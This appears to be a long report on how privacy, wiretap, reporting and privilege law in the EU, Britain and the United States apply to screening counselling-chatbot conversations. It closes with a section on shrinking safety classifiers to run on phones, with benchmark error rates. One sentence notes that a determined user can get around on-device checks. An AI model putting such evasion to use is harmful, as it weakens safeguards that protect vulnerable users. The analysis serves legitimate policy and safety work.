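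Article 5 also restricts later uses of the data. A company that collected messages for safety must check whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one. It must consider the link between the two purposes, the sensitivity of the data and the possible consequences for users. Training a better self-harm classifier is closer to the original purpose than training a general chatbot, but a user who had switched training off could still reasonably argue that she did not expect either use.

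Under Article 15, users can ask the controller for a copy of their data and ask who receives it. The copy should normally include flags and scores linked to them, but the controller can withhold parts that would harm other people's rights. OpenAI redirects such requests to its business customer, so a user of a counselling app should write to the app's provider.

### Does the standard contract fit a counselling app?

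Article 28 requires a written contract between controller and processor that describes the data and binds the processor to the controller's instructions. OpenAI's contract does both and commits the company to confidentiality, security, prompt notice of breaches and deletion when the agreement ends. The customer can audit OpenAI at most once a year and at its own expense. Where the law permits, OpenAI can offer a summary of existing audit reports instead. If the customer objects to a new subcontractor within 30 days and they can't agree on a solution, either side may end the contract for the services that depend on that subcontractor. A small counselling firm will rarely be able to do more than read the audit summary and end the contract for those services if it objects to a subcontractor.

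The contract states that "no sensitive data is intended to be transferred" unless a user includes it unexpectedly. People who open a counselling app can be expected to write about their health, so this description doesn't fit the app, though it may be accurate for a shop's customer-service bot. The app's operator should negotiate a description that matches the data it sends. The contract also makes the operator, as the customer, promise that it has given all necessary notices and obtained all necessary consents, which leaves it with much of the risk under Article 9.

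### Does the app need an impact assessment?

Article 35 requires a company to assess the risks before it uses data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. In its draft, the EDPB expected voluntary searches for illegal content to meet several of the usual criteria for requiring an assessment, including scoring people and monitoring them systematically. The counselling app also handles health data on a large scale, so it almost certainly needs an assessment. The company would have to describe the screening, explain why it is necessary, and set out the risks and what it is doing about them. If the risk remained high after that, the company would have to consult the regulator before starting.

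The app's assessment would be a good place to record results that providers rarely publish, such as the share of flags that are wrong in each language, but the GDPR does not require the app to publish the assessment. The DSA does require many intermediaries to disclose possible error rates for their automated moderation, but that helps chatbot users only if the service counts as an intermediary.

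### May the data go to the United States?

The GDPR allows transfers out of Europe if the European Commission has approved the destination's data protection, or if the company adds safeguards such as standard contractual clauses. Customers in the EU contract with OpenAI's Irish company, which can send data to the United States on either basis. British data go to the American company under the standard clauses with a British addendum.

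The app also has to consider whether American law would prevent OpenAI from keeping the promises in those clauses. The Court of Justice struck down EU–US data-transfer arrangements in 2015 and 2020 because of American surveillance. In September 2025, the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to their successor. Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), issued new guidance in January 2026 with a three-step test for transfers, according to Harbottle & Lewis' *Data protection update*. Storing the messages in Europe avoids only part of the problem, because letting an employee in California read them can also count as a transfer.

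### Can a classifier act without a person?

Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Showing a helpline number would rarely have such an effect. Closing the account of someone who depends on the app might, and sending the police to a user's home surely would.

Adding a reviewer helps only if the reviewer can really change the result. According to the EDPB's draft, a decision still counts as fully automated if the person draws strongly on the system's recommendation. The counselling app's reviewers have about a minute for each message, so they might find it hard to show that they do more than confirm the scores. To judge properly, a reviewer has to read more of the conversation, so the protection against automated decisions conflicts with privacy. The app can reduce the conflict by letting the classifier take only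 mild steps on its own and saving human review for serious ones.

The app may let software decide alone if the user explicitly consents, if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, or if a law allows it with suitable safeguards. For decisions based on health data, it needs her explicit consent or a substantial public interest. The European Data Protection Board accepts in its final guidelines that the Digital Services Act supplies suitable safeguards for content moderation, which helps services that the Act covers.

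Google (2025) called the draft's reading of Article 22 "unreasonably expansive", objecting to how it treats removing illegal content and suspending accounts. A large platform could hardly have a person check every piece of spam before removing it. The case for human review is stronger for account suspensions, which can cut someone off from years of messages.

### What has Britain changed?

The British rules are largely the same, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened some of them. Bevan Brittan's *Data Matters April 2026* (2026) reports that most of the Act's changes had taken effect by late April 2026. One is a new legal ground for processing data, called "recognised legitimate interests", which covers a short list of purposes, including preventing or detecting crime, responding to emergencies and safeguarding vulnerable people. A company relying on this ground must still need the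 data for the purpose, but it no longer has to weigh its interest against the user's. The ICO published guidance on the new ground in March, according to LexisNexis' *UK and EU information law weekly* (2026).

| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Screening to protect a child | Usually legitimate interests, with balancing | Recognised legitimate interest, without balancing |
| Voluntary reports to the police | Possible in individual cases; not in principle a legitimate interest | Recognised legitimate interest, if the data are necessary |
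| Health data | Explicit consent, or another exception such as a specific law | The same, with written conditions for counselling and safeguarding |
| Significant decisions by software alone | Restricted for all personal data | Restricted mainly for health and other sensitive data |

The safeguarding ground covers everyone under 18. It covers an adult only if the app's operator has reason to suspect that she needs care and support, is at risk of harm, and can't protect herself because of those needs. Many grieving adults would not qualify, so the operator would still have to apply the ordinary balancing test to them.

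British law is more specific about health data. One condition in the Data Protection Act 2018 can allow such data to be used for confidential counselling without consent if, for example, asking for consent would undermine the service. The screening must also serve a substantial public interest, and the app's operator must keep a written policy on how it handles the data. An operator that asks everyone to accept its terms at sign-up might struggle to explain why it couldn't ask for consent to screening then. A separate condition covers the safeguarding of children and adults at risk.

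The looser rule on automated decisions makes little difference to the counselling app. The app still faces strict limits when a decision uses health data, and a company that relies on a recognised legitimate interest can't let software make a significant decision alone.

The ICO published guidance on content moderation on 16 February 2024, before these changes. It accompanies the Online Safety Act, Britain's law on illegal and harmful content, and covers lawful grounds, openness with users and automated decisions, according to Inside Global Tech's *ICO releases guidance on content moderation and data protection* (2024). Bird & Bird's *The ICO publishes long awaited content moderation guidance* explains that it also applies to moderation the Act does not require, so companies that screen conversations voluntarily must still consider it. Bird & Bird found the ICO more pragmatic than the EU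 in some areas.

Another law firm, Wiggin, says companies must tell users why they moderate, what decisions they make with the information and how users can exercise their rights. They should also check regularly that their purposes have not expanded. If the counselling app began by screening for suicide risk and later started screening for fraud too, it would have to update its explanation to users.

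### Are chatbot conversations confidential communications?

The EU's ePrivacy Directive forbids anyone but the users from intercepting or storing communications without the users' consent, unless a law authorises it. Since December 2020 it has covered messaging apps as well as telephone companies. If it also covered chatbots, their providers could no longer rely on the GDPR's "legitimate interests" ground. Wünschelbaum's legal analysis *Without Prejudice to What?* cites a 2025 ruling in which the Court of Justice held that the GDPR's grounds are unavailable for data use that the ePrivacy rules specifically govern.

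A conversation with a chatbot probably falls outside these rules. EU law defines the messaging services they cover as ones that let people exchange information with a limited number of other people whom they choose, and a user who writes only to an AI model is not writing to another person. This reading of the definition is not settled, and it would not hold for every feature. If the app let the user message a human counsellor, that exchange would look much more like an ordinary private message. An AI agent that opens the user's inbox is harder to classify, because the emails were private communications between people before the agent read them.

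The same question determines whether chatbots need the EU's temporary exemption for scanning for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The exemption, introduced in 2021, allowed messaging services to scan private messages voluntarily despite the ePrivacy rules. It lapsed in April 2026 after the Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament failed to agree on an extension. Parliament had refused to let scanning continue without court oversight. Euronews' *EU countries consider risky move to revive message-scanning regime* (2026) reports that governments looked for a way to bring the exemption back in June.

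Parliament then dropped its demand for court approval and asked only that encrypted communications be excluded, according to Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal*. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported that the EU revived the exemption in July. It runs until 8 April 2028, according to Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks for child sexual abuse material*.

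If chatbots fall outside the ePrivacy rules, OpenAI did not need this exemption to compare images uploaded to ChatGPT with known illegal ones, and the gap from April to July did not affect that work. OpenAI would still have needed to comply with the GDPR.

The EU has been negotiating a permanent law for four years. By June 2026, the dispute was over whether services may voluntarily scan all their users or must scan only those under suspicion, according to *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026). Talks in late September ended without agreement on permanent voluntary scanning, according to *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* (Breyer, 2026). Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, campaigns against the scanning and welcomed the result.

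### Are safety signals personal data?

Some newer designs send the provider a safety signal, such as "self-harm, high severity", instead of the conversation. If the signal did not count as personal data for the provider, most of the duties described above would not apply to the provider's use of it. The leading case on this question is *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice decided on 4 September 2025.

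The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key. The court held that coded data are personal data for a recipient only if the recipient has means it could reasonably be expected to use to identify the people. The agency, which kept the key, still had to treat the comments as personal data. Whether it had to tell people about recipients depended on its own position when it collected the comments, not on Deloitte's.

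Suppose the counselling app sends its provider only a category, a severity and a random code for the user. The app can match the code to the user, so the signal is still personal data for the app, and the app should name the provider in its privacy notice. The signal might not be personal data for the provider if the provider has no realistic way to identify the user. But if the provider also holds the user's messages, it may be able to identify her from what she wrote about her family or job.

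The provider's position also weakens as the signal becomes more useful. To notice a pattern over several weeks, the provider needs each user to keep the same code. The GDPR's preamble mentions "singling out" as one way to identify a person, and a lasting code does roughly that. A new code for every conversation would protect the user better, but the provider could no longer connect her conversations. If the code identified only the app, the provider would learn that one of many users had sent something alarming, which reveals little about any particular person.

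In July 2026, the EDPB adopted guidelines on anonymous data that take the ruling into account, according to Europrivacy's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI*. British courts do not have to follow the ruling but may consider it.

### What else is the EU changing?

One of the European Commission's "Digital Omnibus" proposals could affect safety signals more directly by changing the GDPR's definition of personal data. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, strongly opposed the change and warned that it could narrow the definition and weaken privacy, according to Harbottle & Lewis. A narrower definition would make it easier for a provider to treat coded signals as outside the GDPR, including signals it could later link to a person by obtaining more data.

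A separate part of the package, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026). It changes the timetable and some duties in the EU's AI Act. A chatbot provider that complies with the AI Act must still justify its screening under the GDPR.

In September 2026, the EDPB also adopted guidelines on how regulators should use fines alongside their other powers. Those other powers could matter more to the counselling app than a fine, because a regulator can order a company to stop using data in a particular way. An order to stop sending messages to an outside classifier would leave the app without screening until it found a replacement.

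The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, published on 17 September, covers general chatbots and AI companions. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it would require child-safety testing, limit designs likely to make children emotionally dependent on an AI, and restrict how services use earlier conversations. Depending on its final wording, that last rule could make it harder for services to notice when a teenager's messages grow more desperate over several weeks. The firm does not expect the Act to be adopted before 2028.

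## What does United States law forbid, allow and require?

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, but several narrower laws apply to screening. Wiretap and health-privacy laws can make the counselling app liable for showing its users' messages to another company. But other laws require the app to respond when a user seems suicidal and to report child abuse material that it finds.

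### When is a classifier company an eavesdropper?

Under the federal Wiretap Act, a company may intercept a conversation if one party to it consents, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong (U.S. Department of Justice's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions*). The counselling app is a party to its users' conversations, so it can normally give a moderation service the consent that federal law requires.

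California is stricter. Section 631 of its 1967 Invasion of Privacy Act forbids an outsider to read a message in transit without the consent of everyone in the conversation. People can sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their actual losses, whichever is greater. If 100,000 Californians used the app and a court counted one violation for each, the app and the moderation company could face claims of $500 million.

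A party to a conversation cannot eavesdrop on it, so liability depends largely on whether the moderation company counts as an outsider. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the Northern District of California traced this question to two older cases. In 1975, a court found that a man who taped his own phone call had not broken the law. In 1985, California's Supreme Court allowed a claim against someone who had secretly listened to a call between a man and his ex-wife at her request, because the listener was an "unannounced second auditor". A moderation service resembles both the tape recorder and the secret listener in some ways.

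Judges have developed two tests for whether a vendor is an outsider to a conversation. Under the extension test, a vendor that only serves its client is a tool, like a tape recorder. Under the capability test, a vendor is an outsider if it could use the conversation for its own purposes, even if it never does.

In *Ambriz v. Google*, a judge applied the capability test to a Google product that provides a virtual agent for other businesses' customer-service calls. Google argued that it only supplied a tool and had not trained its AI on the calls. The judge refused to dismiss the case on 10 February 2025, according to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025). At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that Google broke the law.

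Taken literally, the capability test would cover almost any outside classifier, because a company that receives readable text can usually find another use for it. But one judge applied the test more narrowly in 2023, finding an early complaint against the software company Salesforce too weak because it did not show that Salesforce could use the chats for anything except passing them to its client.

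### Why later rulings differ

Several later judges have sided with the plaintiffs, but mostly in cases where the vendor had allegedly reused the conversations. In *Taylor*, a woman ordering a pizza from Domino's reached an AI assistant run by ConverseNow, whose website advertised that its system learned from millions of calls. In November 2025, a judge allowed a similar claim against the call-analysis company Invoca (Farley and Saladrigas's *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (2026)). In August 2026, another judge let claims proceed against the note-taking service Otter.AI, which had allegedly used recorded meetings to develop its own models (Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026)). These claims might have survived under either test. *Ambriz* is therefore the more worrying ruling for a moderation company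 that uses the text only to return scores.

Plaintiffs have had more trouble when they needed evidence. In the Ninth Circuit's *Gutierrez v. Converse Inc* (2025), a customer sued over the chat feature that Salesforce ran on Converse's website. The court found that her evidence showed at most that Salesforce could read her messages, but the law requires that it read them or tried to. The decision is not binding precedent, and it addresses a different point from *Ambriz*, which concerned who counts as an outsider. It may also help a classifier company less than it helped Salesforce, because a company that scores every message for signs of self-harm can hardly argue that it only carried the text.

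The counselling app's better defence may be that its own server receives and decrypts each message before sending out a copy, so no message is intercepted in transit. In October 2025, a federal judge rejected a claim against an eating-disorder clinic because the plaintiff could not show interception in transit, and called on California's legislature to clarify the law (Inside Class Actions, *California Court Grants Summary Judgment for Defendant*, 2025). A retailer won on the same ground after its expert showed that the chat vendor could not have intercepted messages in transit (Inside Class Actions, *California Court Dismisses Wiretapping Claims Regarding Retailer's Website Chat Feature*, 2026). This defence would be harder to make if the vendor's software ran inside the app and received the text directly from the user.

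Plaintiffs in federal court must also show a real injury. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (Aiello, 2025) argues that the Ninth Circuit undercut *Ambriz* when it dismissed a suit over routine website tracking for lack of actual harm. But messages to a counsellor are much more private than clicks on a shopping site. In *M.G. v. Therapymatch, Inc.*, a judge in the Northern District of California refused to dismiss a suit by a man who had told a therapist-finding service about stress at work and problems in his marriage.

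Federal claims have also produced mixed results. In January 2026, a judge in Illinois dismissed a claim against RingCentral, which transcribed and analysed calls to dental clinics. The Wiretap Act exempts what a communications provider does in the ordinary course of business, and AI analysis was central to the service that RingCentral sold. A company that only scores text might not qualify for this exemption, because it may not count as a communications provider. The federal claim against Otter survived. According to Wealth Solutions Report's *Your AI Notetaker Just Became a Liability*, of the people in the meeting, only Otter's account holder had consented to the recording.

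None of these rulings was about a safety classifier. A judge may have more sympathy for a company that looks for suicidal users than for one that studies sales calls, but section 631 has no general exception for safety. Similar claims are pending over ChatGPT and Grok (Dinzeo's *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law* (2026)). At least one suit against OpenAI concerns advertising trackers on its website rather than screening (PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google*). California's legislature passed a bill in August 2026 to narrow some privacy suits, but the bill does not change section 631 (Fenwick's *California Legislature Passes SB 690* (2026)).

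The app's simplest protection is to ask for consent before the first message, in a notice that names the moderation company and explains what it does. Farley and Saladrigas warn that a vague notice such as "this call may be recorded" may be inadequate when another company analyses the call as it happens.

### Health-privacy contracts

HIPAA, the main federal health-privacy law, covers health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the companies that handle patient data for them. Before a hospital gives patient data to such a company, the two must sign a business associate agreement, which limits what the company may do with the data and requires it to report breaches. If a hospital offered the counselling app to its patients, it would need an agreement with the app's operator, and the operator would need one with the moderation company.

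These agreements restrict reuse more than screening. The moderation company could score patients' messages for the app, but it could not train a general-purpose classifier on them just because it had them. The agreements also don't guarantee quick deletion, as Anthropic's two-year exception for flagged messages shows.

HIPAA probably doesn't apply to an app that people download themselves, with no clinic or insurer involved. Some states fill this gap. California treats businesses that offer certain mental-health apps as health-care providers under its medical confidentiality law. Utah restricts mental-health chatbots from sharing what users write, but lets them share health information with a contractor that the chatbot needs to work, if both follow HIPAA's rules. An app could argue that this exception covers a contractor that runs a classifier, because the app can't work safely without one.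 Illinois bars companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional, so better privacy terms would not make the app lawful there if it promised therapy.

### Broken promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, including about privacy. It accused the online counselling service BetterHelp of promising to keep users' health information private and then sharing it with Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising. In 2023, BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million and to stop sharing health data for advertising.

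The counselling app would run a similar risk if it told users that their conversations were "completely private" while sending every message to a moderation company. It could avoid much of that risk by describing the screening accurately. The FTC's power over deception therefore does more to make companies honest about screening than to limit how much they screen, although the agency can also act against practices it considers unfair.

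The FTC can require a company to delete AI models trained on data it should have deleted. In 2021, it required the photo app Everalbum, which had kept photos from deactivated accounts, to delete facial-recognition models built with users' photos. A provider that promised to delete chats and then trained a safety classifier on them could face a similar order. But the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive promise, and users can't sue under the FTC Act.

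### A duty to report child abuse, but not to search for it

Section 2258A of the federal criminal code (U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*) requires online providers to report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children once they have "actual knowledge" of it. The *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) extended this duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of children. Text as well as images can therefore trigger a report, for example when an adult uses a chat feature to arrange to meet a child for sex.

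A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first failure if it has at least 100 million monthly users, or up to $600,000 if it has fewer. For later failures, the maximum rises to $1 million for the larger providers and $850,000 for the smaller ones.

PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A* explains that section 2258A does not require providers to monitor users or scan for this material. The counselling app could choose not to scan at all without breaching it. If the app does scan and a reviewer confirms an illegal image, it has to report the image. The law thus gives a company that would rather not know a reason to avoid scanning, although large providers scan anyway.

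It is less clear whether a classifier's flag alone gives a provider actual knowledge. A flag on a new image is weaker evidence than a hash match, so providers have good reason to let a person check uncertain flags.

After making a report, a provider must preserve its contents for one year, up from 90 days before 2024. It must also preserve other reasonably accessible material that may provide context about the image or the person, which could include part of the surrounding conversation. Providers may keep the contents longer to fight child exploitation. If Anthropic kept reporting at the rate of early 2026, it would have to preserve material from about 30,000 reports at any given time, even if it had promised customers by contract to delete that material.

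### Chatbots that must watch for suicidal users

California and New York go further than federal law by requiring companion chatbots to respond to signs that a user may be suicidal. Companion chatbots are those designed or able to keep up something like a personal relationship with the user.

| | California's SB 243 | New York's companion law |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2026 | November 2025 |
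| Main duty | Have a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services | Make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and refer users to crisis services |
| Reporting | Annual figures to the state from July 2027 | None |
| Who enforces it | Injured people, who can seek at least $1,000 per violation | The state attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day |

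The counselling app probably falls under both laws if it remembers users and talks with them about their lives over weeks, but a bot that only answers billing questions would not.

A company must notice when a user writes about suicide, which it can hardly do without some automated screening. But neither law requires it to store the conversation, show it to a reviewer or call the police. The company could run a classifier on its own server, display a helpline number and delete the score. California's annual report must include how many times the company referred users to crisis services and must leave out personal information, so the company would need to keep only a running total.

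The laws may still encourage companies to keep more data. If a user dies and her family sues, the company will want to prove that its app showed her the helpline number. A record of the notice and when it appeared would usually be enough, but a cautious lawyer might advise keeping the whole conversation. California also requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, and a company may want old conversations to test whether its method works. It could instead test the method on a small sample from users who agreed to take part.

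### How the government gets stored conversations

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets the main rules for when American authorities can obtain data from online services. How it applies to chatbots is not fully settled, but it would work roughly as follows:

| What the authorities want | What they usually need |
|---|---|
| A user's name, payment details and log-in times | A subpoena, which often needs no judge's approval |
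| The text of conversations | A warrant from a judge, based on probable cause |
| Text about an emergency that threatens death or serious injury | Nothing, if the provider chooses to disclose it |
| Preservation of data while they seek a warrant | A request, which lasts 90 days and is renewable |

The Act allows the authorities to get some older messages without a warrant. But a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of email, and large providers have generally insisted on one since then. The authorities do not have to notify the user when they use a warrant, and a judge can order the provider not to tell the user either.

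It is unclear how courts would treat classifier scores. The Act defines the contents of a message to include information about its "substance, purport, or meaning". A high self-harm score indicates something about what the user wrote, so a judge could reasonably require a warrant. The police might reply that the score is the company's own business record. Deleting the text but keeping the scores could therefore leave the user with less legal protection for what remains.

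Screening may weaken the Act's protection in another way. When a service stores or processes data for customers, the Act protects the contents only if the provider has no right to access them for other purposes. If a chatbot falls in this category, the government could argue that a company's right to train on conversations removes the protection. The Constitution might still require a warrant for the conversations, because the Supreme Court decided in 2018 that people can keep a privacy interest in some sensitive records held by a company.

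The emergency exception permits disclosure but does not require it. To use it, the provider must believe in good faith that the danger justifies disclosing the text without delay. If a user wrote that she had just taken an overdose, the app could send the relevant messages to emergency services. It could not use the exception to send them every flagged conversation in case one was urgent. A company that chooses to report a threat of violence to the police relies on the same exception.

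A preservation request covers data the provider already has and does not require the provider to start recording, so it would have little effect under zero data retention (ZDR).

### When a company's search replaces a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If a company opens a file and tells the police what it found, the police may generally look at the same file without a warrant, as long as they go no further than the company did. This matters for screening because a classifier often examines a file that no person at the company has opened.

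Federal appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open files that a company's system has matched to known abuse images. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), Google's system matched two files with the hashes of known abuse images, and a detective opened them without a warrant. The Sixth Circuit allowed this because the match made it virtually certain what the files showed. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit required a warrant for four matched images because nobody at Google had looked at them before reporting them, and the investigator learned more by opening them than he had from Google's label. The Second Circuit took a similar view in 2024, but it let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

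Even the reasoning in *Miller* would not easily extend to the counselling app's classifier, because a hash match is almost certain to be right, while most of the classifier's flags are wrong. A court that accepted a hash match in place of a person looking at the content could well reject a classifier's flag.

Human review by the company protects users from reports based on mistaken flags, but it can also let the police read the same conversation without a warrant, at least where the company may lawfully pass it on. If the reviewer read only one message, the police would normally need a warrant to read the rest.

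These rules also help explain why section 2258A does not require searches. If Congress ordered providers to scan every conversation, courts might treat the providers as government agents. The Fourth Amendment would then apply to the scanning, and defendants could ask judges to exclude the resulting evidence.

### Are conversations with an AI privileged?

Legal privilege can keep a conversation out of court even when the authorities have obtained it lawfully. In 2025, Bradley Heppner, an executive under investigation for fraud, used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, which he later shared with his lawyers. FBI agents searching his home found about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude, and his lawyers argued that prosecutors should not be allowed to read them.

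In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) rejected Heppner's claim that attorney-client privilege covered his exchanges with Claude. The privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff wrote that this "alone disposes" of the claim.

His second reason was Anthropic's privacy policy. In it, Anthropic told users that it collected what they wrote and what Claude answered, used this data for training, and could disclose it to others, including regulators. Heppner therefore could not reasonably expect confidentiality. Rakoff also cited an order in the New York Times litigation, which held that users lack substantial privacy interests in chats they voluntarily give to a provider that normally keeps them.

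As in *Ambriz*, what the company could do with the data counted against confidentiality, and Rakoff did not ask whether anyone at Anthropic had read Heppner's chats or trained on them. But Heppner would have lost even if Anthropic had promised to delete everything immediately, because Claude is not a lawyer. The documents came from his home, so deleting Anthropic's copies would not have kept them from the FBI.

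The provider's rights matter more when a user types in something that was already privileged. Heppner's lawyers said that some of his prompts contained information they had given him. Rakoff answered that Heppner had waived any privilege by sharing that information with Claude and Anthropic, and again cited the privacy policy. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* suggests that a business service with strict confidentiality terms might lead to a different result on waiver. Rakoff also left open the possibility that Claude could have counted as the lawyers' agent if they had told Heppner to use it.

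Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) rejects the broader claim that using AI for legal matters automatically waives privilege. Rakoff also refused to apply work-product protection, a separate protection for materials prepared for a lawsuit, because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy. He acknowledged that another judge in the same district had taken a wider view of the protection in 2021. AI Law Wiki lists another ruling, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, that protected work prepared with AI.

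Like Heppner, the counselling app's users probably could not claim privilege. The Supreme Court recognised a privilege for confidential conversations with licensed psychotherapists in 1996, but an AI model has no licence. Rakoff quoted an article's argument that every recognised privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship". A user who tells the app about her drinking could therefore have those messages used against her in a custody dispute, while the same words to a licensed therapist would usually have some protection.

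## Can the screening run on the user's own device?

Some of the screening can run on the device. If the counselling app checked for signs of suicide on each user's phone, it would not have to send messages to a moderation company, where a thief could steal them or a court could demand them. Phones can now run classifiers that score close to much larger ones on standard tests. But a check on the phone mostly helps people who want it, because someone determined to misuse an AI can get around it. And if the model that answers the user runs in the cloud, the message has to leave the phone anyway.

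### How to shrink a classifier

A classifier's size depends on how many parameters (numbers learned in training) it has and how many bits each one takes up. A billion parameters need about 2 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, but half a gigabyte at 4 bits. To shrink a classifier, developers remove parameters, store them less precisely, or both.

Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, explain how Meta cut one of its safety classifiers from 2.8 gigabytes to 0.44. They began by pruning the model, or removing the parts that contribute least. They ran sample text through it, measured how much each of its 16 layers changed the text's internal representation, and dropped four layers. They also thinned out the remaining layers.

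Next they rounded almost every remaining parameter to one of 16 values, so that each took 4 bits. Each group of parameters had its own scale, so that a few large numbers would not make the rounding less accurate for all the others. They rounded most of the model during training so that it could adjust. They then removed most of the output layer. A language model can normally produce about 128,000 different words and word fragments, but this one needed only 20, such as "safe", "unsafe" and the category numbers.

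Finally, they trained the small model to imitate the answers of a model with 8 billion parameters, a technique called distillation. The small model ran on an ordinary Motorola phone and began its answer within 2.5 seconds.

Meta's internal tests show what the shrinking cost. These are the shares of harmless texts that each version wrongly flagged:

| Llama Guard 3 version | Size | English | French | German | Hindi |
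|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9 GB | 4.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| 1 billion, uncompressed | 2.8 GB | 9.0% | 1.2% | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| 1 billion, compressed | 0.4 GB | 8.4% | 7.2% | 13.5% | 10.4% |

In English, compression did no harm, and the extra false flags came from starting with a smaller model. In French and German, the compressed version made far more mistakes than the uncompressed one, which a developer who tested only in English would have missed.

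### How close do small classifiers come?

Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma, both from 2024, are now mainly points of comparison. Meta's next version, Llama Guard 4, grew to 12 billion parameters, while other developers built smaller classifiers. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family that starts at 0.6 billion parameters, and *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion. Astroware AI makes two classifiers with 0.8 billion parameters each. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) checks what users write, and HaloGuard 2.0 checks what the AI replies.

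*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) collects scores for all of these on the same English tests. The F1 scores below combine the share of harmful texts that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are right, and a perfect score is 100. The memory column is calculated from the number of parameters, and a running model needs somewhat more.

| Classifier | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | User messages | AI replies |
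|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, smallest | 0.6 billion | 0.3 GB | 84.7 | 81.3 |
| HaloGuard 1.0 and 2.0 | 0.8 billion each | 0.4 GB each | 90.9 | 83.6 |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 1.5 GB | 88.9 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3Guard, largest | 8 billion | 4 GB | 86.2 | 83.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 6 GB | 75.9 | 68.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 21 billion | 10.5 GB | 88.1 | 80.9 |
| ShieldGemma, largest | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 70.0 | 65.6 |

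Training matters more than size here, since the smallest model beats the largest by about 15 points. Within a family, though, larger models usually score higher. Qwen3Guard's largest version scores about two points higher than its smallest. On a multilingual test in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), that family's 0.6-billion-parameter version averaged 83.6 and its 8-billion-parameter version 88.4.

An operator's choice of settings can matter as much as the model's size. Qwen3Guard has a middle category for controversial text, and the operator decides whether to count it as unsafe. On the same multilingual test, counting it as safe raised the 4-billion-parameter version's score from 79.6 to 86.8. Moving from the 0.6-billion version to the 4-billion one raised the score by only about four points.

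HaloGuard's lead is less reliable than it looks. Lenin and colleagues studied an early version's mistakes on the six tests of AI replies, wrote new training examples to correct them, and then reported scores on the same tests, though they kept copies of the test questions out of the training data. We can probably conclude that a classifier small enough for a phone can perform nearly as well as one ten times its size, but not that it performs better.

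A model with a good F1 score can still make many errors. Across the six tests, HaloGuard 2.0 wrongly flagged 14.3% of safe replies and missed 19.5% of harmful ones. These tests contain many deliberately difficult cases, so both rates should be much lower in ordinary conversation. The counselling app would need lower rates, because flagging 14.3% of its harmless messages would produce about 143,000 false flags a day.

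*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) is smaller still, with 0.3 billion parameters. Most of the larger classifiers generate their verdict word by word, but GLiGuard produces all its labels in a single pass. On a server's graphics processor (GPU), it took 26 milliseconds to check a short text, against 426 for the largest Qwen3Guard. It scored 87.7 on user messages, a point lower than that model, but on a test of replies to harmless questions that sound dangerous, it scored 74.3 against 92.1. That is a serious weakness for a counselling app, where people often mention death and pills without being in danger.

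Few developers publish speeds measured on phones. *MobileGrail* (2026) reports them for classifiers that check the actions of AI agents operating a phone. On a recent high-end Android chip, the classifiers took about five seconds and used 1.1 to 3.7 gigabytes of memory. An online model called from the same phone took about as long. These classifiers read screenshots and write out their reasoning, so scoring a short message should be quicker. Storing the parameters less precisely lowered the score on the main measure by at most 1.4 percentage points.

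### Can a phone recognise someone at risk?

The tests in the table mainly contain requests for harmful help and the answers to them. They don't measure what the counselling app needs most, which is to recognise when a person is thinking of suicide, even if that person doesn't ask for anything.

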